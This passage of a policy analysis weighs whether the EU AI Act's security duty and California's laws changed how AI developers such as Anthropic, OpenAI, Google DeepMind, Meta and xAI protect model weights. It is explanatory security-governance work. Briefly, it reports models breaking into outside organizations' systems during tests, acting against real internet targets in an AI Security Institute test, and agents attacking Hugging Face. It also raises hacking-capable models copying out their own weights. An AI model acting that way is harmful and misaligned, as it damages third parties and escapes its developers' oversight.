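| Anthropic | Offered support if amended; later thought the benefits "likely" outweighed the costs | Supported | Supported | In 2024, opposed state control over the contents of protocols; proposed "full securing" instead of deleting weights |
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules | On neither list | Supported | No known position on SB 1047's security duty; favored mandatory cybersecurity by August 2026 |
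| Google | Own position on the security and audit provisions unknown; CCIA sought a veto | On neither list; CCIA opposed unless amended | Own position unknown; CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed | None known in these debates |
| Meta | Own position on the security and audit provisions unknown; CCIA sought a veto | On neither list; CCIA opposed unless amended | Own position unknown; CCIA opposed | None known in these debates |

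## Whether the duties changed how developers protect weights

Since the duties began, developers have published more about how they protect weights, and several cite the laws when they do. There is much less evidence that the duties changed the protection itself. Anthropic, which has disclosed the most about its security work, gave reasons other than the duties for its largest changes in 2026.

### Four tests

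A developer that improves its security after a law takes effect may have done so for other reasons. Four tests help separate the law's influence from everything else:

- timing: did the change follow the duty?
- match: does the change resemble what the duty asks for?
- comparison: did developers under the duty change more than developers outside it?
- stated reason: does the developer say that it acted because of the law?

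A change can pass the timing test by chance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it three times in the roughly 22 months before the EU duty began, or about 1.6 times a year. If revisions came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any 12-month period would be 1 − e^−1.6, or about 80%. A new version within a year of a legal deadline is therefore weak evidence that the deadline prompted it. A change can also fail the test even though the law caused it, because companies prepare early. The AI Act became law in August 2024, so a company that tightened its security the following spring may have been preparing to comply.

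Checking whether a company's policy matches the law is a weak test of whether the law changed its behavior, because lawmakers drew on the companies' own policies. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform California's law, New York's law and the EU Code. A company whose policy served as a model for a law will match that law without changing anything. The Code's references to the "state of the art" weaken the test further. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Code nor the AI Act settles what makes a practice state of the art, or who must help decide. If the standard is whatever the leading companies currently do, those companies already meet it.

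A developer's stated reasons for changing how it protects weights can mislead, since it may say it acted voluntarily to get credit or say it acted because of the law to please a regulator. Comparing developers under the duties with those under none would be the most informative test, but nearly every leading developer is under at least one, so there are few to compare them with.

A developer can also change its documents without changing its practice, for example by writing for the first time that it encrypts its weights. Encrypting a server that it used to leave unencrypted would be a change in practice. The state laws mainly require documents, so new documents are partly what legislators wanted. But the EU duty requires actual protection, so a new document alone wouldn't show that the duty had worked.

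### Security before August 2025

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to giving a baseline in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published that July, before the EU duty took effect. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

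This suggests that much of the Code wrote down what several companies already said they did. It is weaker evidence about weights, because the result covers all 16 of the draft's safety and security commitments, and most of those concern other things, such as testing models and reporting incidents. Five companies out of more than a dozen is also fewer than half. The draft listed protections for stored weights only as examples, so a company could have matched it with less than the final Code requires. Stelling and colleagues also compared only documents, so a quote about encryption doesn't show that the company uses it, and they said they weren't assessing legal compliance.

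There is more evidence about Anthropic, which in October 2024 listed the security controls it planned for ASL-3, the stricter tier of its policy, and said that many were already in place. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and only with a hardware key, a written justification and a colleague's approval. The company would keep an inventory of its software, plant fake weights to catch intruders, and hire outside experts to simulate attacks. It also planned to sweep its offices regularly for surveillance equipment, as NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported.

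Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its previous model hadn't required that level, but Anthropic expected that models it would release soon might. Several ASL-3 controls resemble measures that the Code now lists, such as limits on who can access the weights. Anthropic had these controls, or was building them, before the EU duty began, and it gave its own policy as the reason. However, the October 2024 plan included periodic reviews of whether the security program met the company's obligations, including those under "regulations and statutes".

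Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. The Code requires a Security Goal to cover insiders, so ASL-3 may cover fewer of them than the Code requires, depending on whom Anthropic counts as sophisticated. If Anthropic's Security Goal covers people whom ASL-3 excludes, and Anthropic has added controls to meet that Goal, the Code would have changed how Anthropic protects its weights. The AI Office receives the Goal and can check whether this has happened.

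OpenAI also tightened its security before the duty took effect. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had begun scanning fingerprints at some doors, kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, and blocked outgoing connections unless someone approved them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training that model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

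### New frameworks

In November 2025, three months after the EU duty began, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed the frameworks of five American developers. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta frameworks dated from before August 2025. xAI's was from 20 August and Google DeepMind's from 22 September.

By the end of June 2026, all five had published newer documents. Anthropic set out its compliance framework in December 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta replaced their frameworks in April, OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and xAI's current version took effect on 30 June. The timing fits California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, better than it fits the EU duty. But it is weak evidence of the law's influence, because these companies revised their frameworks fairly often before any law required them to have one.

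xAI's wording is the easiest to trace to a legal duty. The company promises to keep a "Security Goal", which is the Code's own term. xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and it wrote in a 2025 framework that the document complied with California's law. The change therefore passes the timing, match and stated-reason tests, but only as a change on paper, because xAI doesn't say what it did differently on its servers.

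In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its target from SL2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The Code requires every Security Goal to cover nearly the same two groups, but Google could have chosen them without the Code, since they are also the obvious next step up RAND's scale. The higher target may not have led to any new control, because Google can still proceed without meeting it.

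Meta didn't sign the Code, but it replaced its framework in the same month as Google did. Meta's promises about the controls are so vague that it is hard to say what they match.

OpenAI names the law most openly, as its governance framework serves both SB 53 and the Code. Some of the framework's contents may be older than either. Its sandboxes "with restricted egress by default" closely resemble the blocked connections that the *Financial Times* had described ten months earlier. The two passages may concern different systems, but if they describe the same policy, the law led OpenAI to publish a control it already had.

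Outside ratings don't show whether security improved, because raters mostly see what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute now compares company frameworks with individual measures from the Code. This makes the frameworks easier to compare with each other, but a company could earn a better grade by describing the same security more fully. A rater would have to test a developer's defenses to place it on RAND's scale.

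### Anthropic's weaker promise

In February 2026, while the EU duty and California's law were both in force, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and promised less than before. It had previously committed to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the structure introduced in February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

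Anthropic's own plan for weight security is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which would stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, appears only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need that level once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or once it can automate the work of top research teams, but it won't commit to reaching SL4 on its own. Once a model can automate that research work, Anthropic's own plan includes finishing some ambitious security research and keeping full records of its AI development.

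Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to build better defenses while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and RAND's judgment that no developer could yet reach SL5. The collective action argument is reasonable, but the usual solution to such a problem is a law that binds every developer, and Anthropic thinks third-party governance of all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. The existing duties require too little to solve the problem. The state laws set no minimum, and the Code's minimum resembles SL3, so no developer has to reach SL4 unless it expects the kind of attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

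*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make promises it won't keep. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The duties therefore didn't stop Anthropic from promising less in its voluntary policy. But they may have limited the consequences, because Anthropic had signed the Code and still had to meet the Code's security commitment.

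### What Anthropic built

As part of the rewrite, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old wording of each goal, so readers can see what changed and when.

Anthropic's first security goal, from February 2026, was to start one to three "moonshot" research projects by 1 April. The candidates included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, a study of whether confidential computing could cover all work on a model, and a trial in which researchers would use models only through an interface, without access to the weights. These are more ambitious versions of measures the Code lists. Anthropic was still treating them as possible experiments six months after the EU duty began, and it chose two other projects.

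One of the two tested how the company could work under extreme security, using networks with little or no connection to the outside. The other aimed to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model.

Anthropic moved the first deadline for its isolated-network project from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on a broad program of smaller security improvements instead. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed people down. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but had not focused on the matching physical security.

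The other project produced a system that runs on live traffic. While building it, Anthropic began signing all text that passes between its internal systems as models generate it, so that it could detect tampering. Anthropic has found one fault through the signatures so far, and it was harmless.

These two projects are changes in practice and the best public evidence that any developer's weight security has improved since August 2025. They pass the timing test but only partly pass the match test, because they go beyond anything the laws specifically require. They fail the stated-reason test. Anthropic says it may one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers", but it names no legal duty as a reason for either project.

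In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and for securing the machines it runs directly. These goals match the EU duty well, since Article 55 covers a model's physical infrastructure. But Anthropic said both areas matter more now because it is building its own data centers. It used to rent all its servers, and it would have to guard its new buildings even without the AI Act.

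Other goals remain unfinished. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and AI systems that search those records for signs of theft or sabotage. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of its list of smaller improvements by July 2027. A thief could exploit any gap left open until then, but having such a list doesn't mean the company is breaking the law.

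Outsiders have had little chance to confirm any of this. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has more than 100 pages, of which about two cover weight security. Under its policy, Anthropic will hire a third party roughly once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures, but the review will not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without checking whether the defenses it describes work. GovAI calls the roadmap and the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting.

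Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar point about the company's reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Changes after the summer's incidents

Anthropic made another set of changes in August 2026. Its models had broken into three outside organizations' systems during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported a separate incident. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July, with their usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, a model acted against real targets on the internet.

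Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and describes changes the company made over the following month. It also announces a planned independent review by METR. According to ai.rud.is, the institute's test was the biggest influence on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, including its appendix on weight security.

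The timing test cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of enforcement here. Anthropic reported its incidents on 30 July, the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August, the institute published its report on 4 August, and the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Anthropic described its changes on 31 August. A change made in August followed the incidents and the start of enforcement almost equally closely. Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason, which is believable because they were public, embarrassing and recent. Enforcement may still have made the company act faster.

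### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was "primarily" to give the company time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

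Anthropic is also replacing other companies' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. This should reduce the risk that a thief gets in through a flaw in a supplier's software, although new code can have flaws that fewer people have looked for. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. Those projects include alignment, so the number doesn't show how many people will work on protecting weights.

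The six-week delay is the biggest sacrifice any developer has publicly linked to weight security, and a company is less likely to accept a delay like that for show than to publish another document. The delay is evidence of effort, but the results won't be known until Anthropic says what it improved.

The delay is also poor evidence that the duties worked. No law required Anthropic to wait. The Code does require adequate security for a capable model both before and after release, so a company that expected its security to be inadequate for its next model would have had a legal reason to pause. But Amodei didn't give that reason. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

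*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for new legislation and describes Anthropic's recent actions as first steps toward following them voluntarily. So if any law influenced these actions, it was a proposed one. Deutscher reports that Amodei also wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test how well developers protect their weights. He would have less reason to ask for this if he thought the current duties already ensured good protection.

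Within hours, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. It isn't clear whether OpenAI did so to protect weights.

The table applies three of the tests to each change. It leaves out the comparison test because that test needs a group of developers.

| Change | Did it follow a duty? | Does it match one? | Stated reason | Paper or practice |
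|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | Two weeks before California's law took effect | Yes, the law requires a framework | The law | Paper |
| Google DeepMind's higher target, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, it adds roughly the attackers in the Code's minimum | None known | Paper |
| Meta's new framework, April 2026 | Yes | Partly | None known | Paper |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | California's law and the Code | Paper |
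| xAI's Security Goal, in its June 2026 framework | Yes | Yes, it uses the Code's term | Compliance with California's law, in a 2025 version | Paper |
| Anthropic's isolated prototypes and signed traffic, 2026 | Yes | Partly, they go further than any duty | Possible attacks by the best-resourced attackers | Practice |
| Anthropic's changes after the incidents, August 2026 | Yes, but they also followed the incidents | Unclear | The incidents | Practice |
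| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Yes | No law requires a delay | A higher standard of its own | Practice |

The developers that cite a law do so for documents. For the changes in practice, Anthropic gave other reasons.

### Comparing developers inside and outside the duties

Comparing American developers with Chinese ones, the most obvious comparison group, gives only weak evidence of whether the duties changed anything. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute covered five American companies along with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and listed a current framework only for the American ones. But that gap predates the duties, since Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within a few months of its own first policy in 2023. The Chinese companies also have fewer private weights to guard, and some of their models may themselves be subject to Article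 55.

Comparing companies that signed the Code with Meta, which refused, doesn't help much either, because Article 55 and California's law apply to Meta too. If Meta's security improved as much as Google's, signing may have made no difference, or the underlying duty may have affected both companies.

A better comparison may be possible inside a single company, because the final Code's specific protections cover weights but not training code. Suppose that in August 2025, 200 people at a developer could open the weights and 200 could open the training code. If a year later only 50 could open the weights but 200 could still open the training code, the Code would be a plausible explanation. If both numbers had fallen to 50, fear of spies or rivals would be a better explanation, because they want the training code too. The company might also have restricted access to the weights first because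 that was easier, so the comparison wouldn't be conclusive.

No developer has published such numbers, but there are hints that companies want to protect more than the Code covers. One candidate project in Anthropic's first roadmap was to identify its most valuable algorithms and find ways to protect them further.

Another comparison is between newer models and those on the EU market before August 2025, for which developers have until August 2027 to comply. If a developer protected its newer models first and planned to extend the same measures to older ones just before the deadline, the law would be the likely cause. This comparison works only if the developer stores the two groups of models separately.

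### Other reasons to improve security

Fear of espionage explains Anthropic's most ambitious security work better than the law does. The Code's required minimum doesn't cover attacks by states, while isolated networks are worth building mainly against attackers as capable as states. Anthropic also reports sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage, but that is a different problem because it doesn't require stealing the weights.

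Fear of competitors seems to have mattered at OpenAI in 2025, if the *Financial Times* was right about DeepSeek. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation requires no access to the weights, so fingerprint scanners and offline computers wouldn't stop it. But the episode could have persuaded OpenAI that rivals were willing to take its work by other means.

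Models that are good at hacking became a more pressing reason to protect weights in 2026. They can help an outside thief find a way in, and they might copy out their own weights. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. Ball says two developments, neither of them a legal duty, changed his mind: AI systems are helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

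Customers and job applicants also pressure companies. Business customers often ask for SOC 2 reports, which OpenAI and xAI both cite. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He writes that customers sometimes have the same effect. This pressure probably works better for certificates and published promises than for a limit on how much data can leave a network, because applicants can't see such a limit.

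These causes can also work together. A security chief asking for more money in September 2026 could have cited both the summer's incidents and the Commission's new power to fine. The company might have agreed only because of both, and even its executives might not know whether the incidents alone would have been enough.

### What the regulator was still asking

In August 2026, after a year of talks with developers, the AI Office formally asked some of them how they prevent theft of their models. This suggests the Office couldn't yet confirm that all of these developers protected their weights adequately, let alone that they did so because of the duty.

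On a more favorable reading, officials may have known the answers from their meetings and wanted them in a form that carries a penalty for lying. Euractiv reported that the Commission also left some providers it had already talked to closely out of the requests, so the Office may have known a lot about some companies and much less about others. Either way, the requests are a reason to doubt any confident claim about what had changed across the industry by that summer.

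### The argument that the duties worked

One argument that the duties worked is that some of their effects may not be public. The European Commission writes that its dialogues since August 2025 were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risks, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. If an official persuaded a company to encrypt its backups in one of those meetings, the public would probably never hear about it.

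The Commission also gave signatories extra time in 2025 because some might not have finished the security measures listed in the Code. So at least some companies probably still had work to do.

The public evidence also comes mostly from Anthropic, where an effect is harder to detect. Anthropic had adopted strict measures before the duties existed and had helped inspire the laws, so it had less to change. A large effect is more likely at a developer that started with weaker security, but such a developer has less reason to publish a dated account of what it lacked.

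Perhaps most importantly, a duty can work by keeping security from getting worse. Suppose a company would have dropped two-person approval for access to weights in 2026 because it slowed researchers down, but kept it because of the Code. Its security would look the same before and after the Code, so all four tests would miss the law's effect. Anthropic's weaker voluntary promise shows that competition can push even a careful company toward weaker security.

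### The argument that they recorded existing practice

Skeptics can point out that the best-documented protections, Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 and OpenAI's tighter office security, came before the EU duty began. Stelling and colleagues also found precedents at several companies for most of the Code's third draft, and Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing existing voluntary commitments into law. A law that copies what companies already promise is unlikely to cause a sudden change when it takes effect.

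Developers' later changes also fit this account. The changes they attributed to the law were documents, and OpenAI's may describe a control that was already in place. Anthropic gave other reasons for its practical changes, and in several cases it went further than the duties require. If the duties were the main reason companies secure weights, companies would be more likely to stop at the legal minimum.

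This account is the more convincing one for Anthropic, but it is less certain for the other developers because there is so little evidence about their practice either way. The laws still have a purpose under either account. A company can abandon a voluntary control whenever it likes, but once it has written that control into a framework under SB 53, California can sue if the company stops following it without changing the framework.

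### Evidence that could settle the question

Most of the missing evidence is private. The AI Office could compare each signatory's first Model Report with its latest one and ask when and why each new security measure came into use. An engineer's request marked "needed for Measure 6.2" would be much better evidence than an executive's essay. The Office could publish the results without naming anyone and with almost no information useful to a thief, for instance by reporting how many signatories had a complete register of their weights in August 2025 and in August 2026.

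Officials would still have to check the answers, which even members of Congress have had trouble getting. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. That information would help show whether such a model could get to the servers that hold its own weights.

Counting thefts can't yet show whether the duties improved security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public cases, so there is no earlier rate against which to measure a decline. If better security helps companies detect more break-ins, the number of known thefts could rise even if fewer thefts occur.
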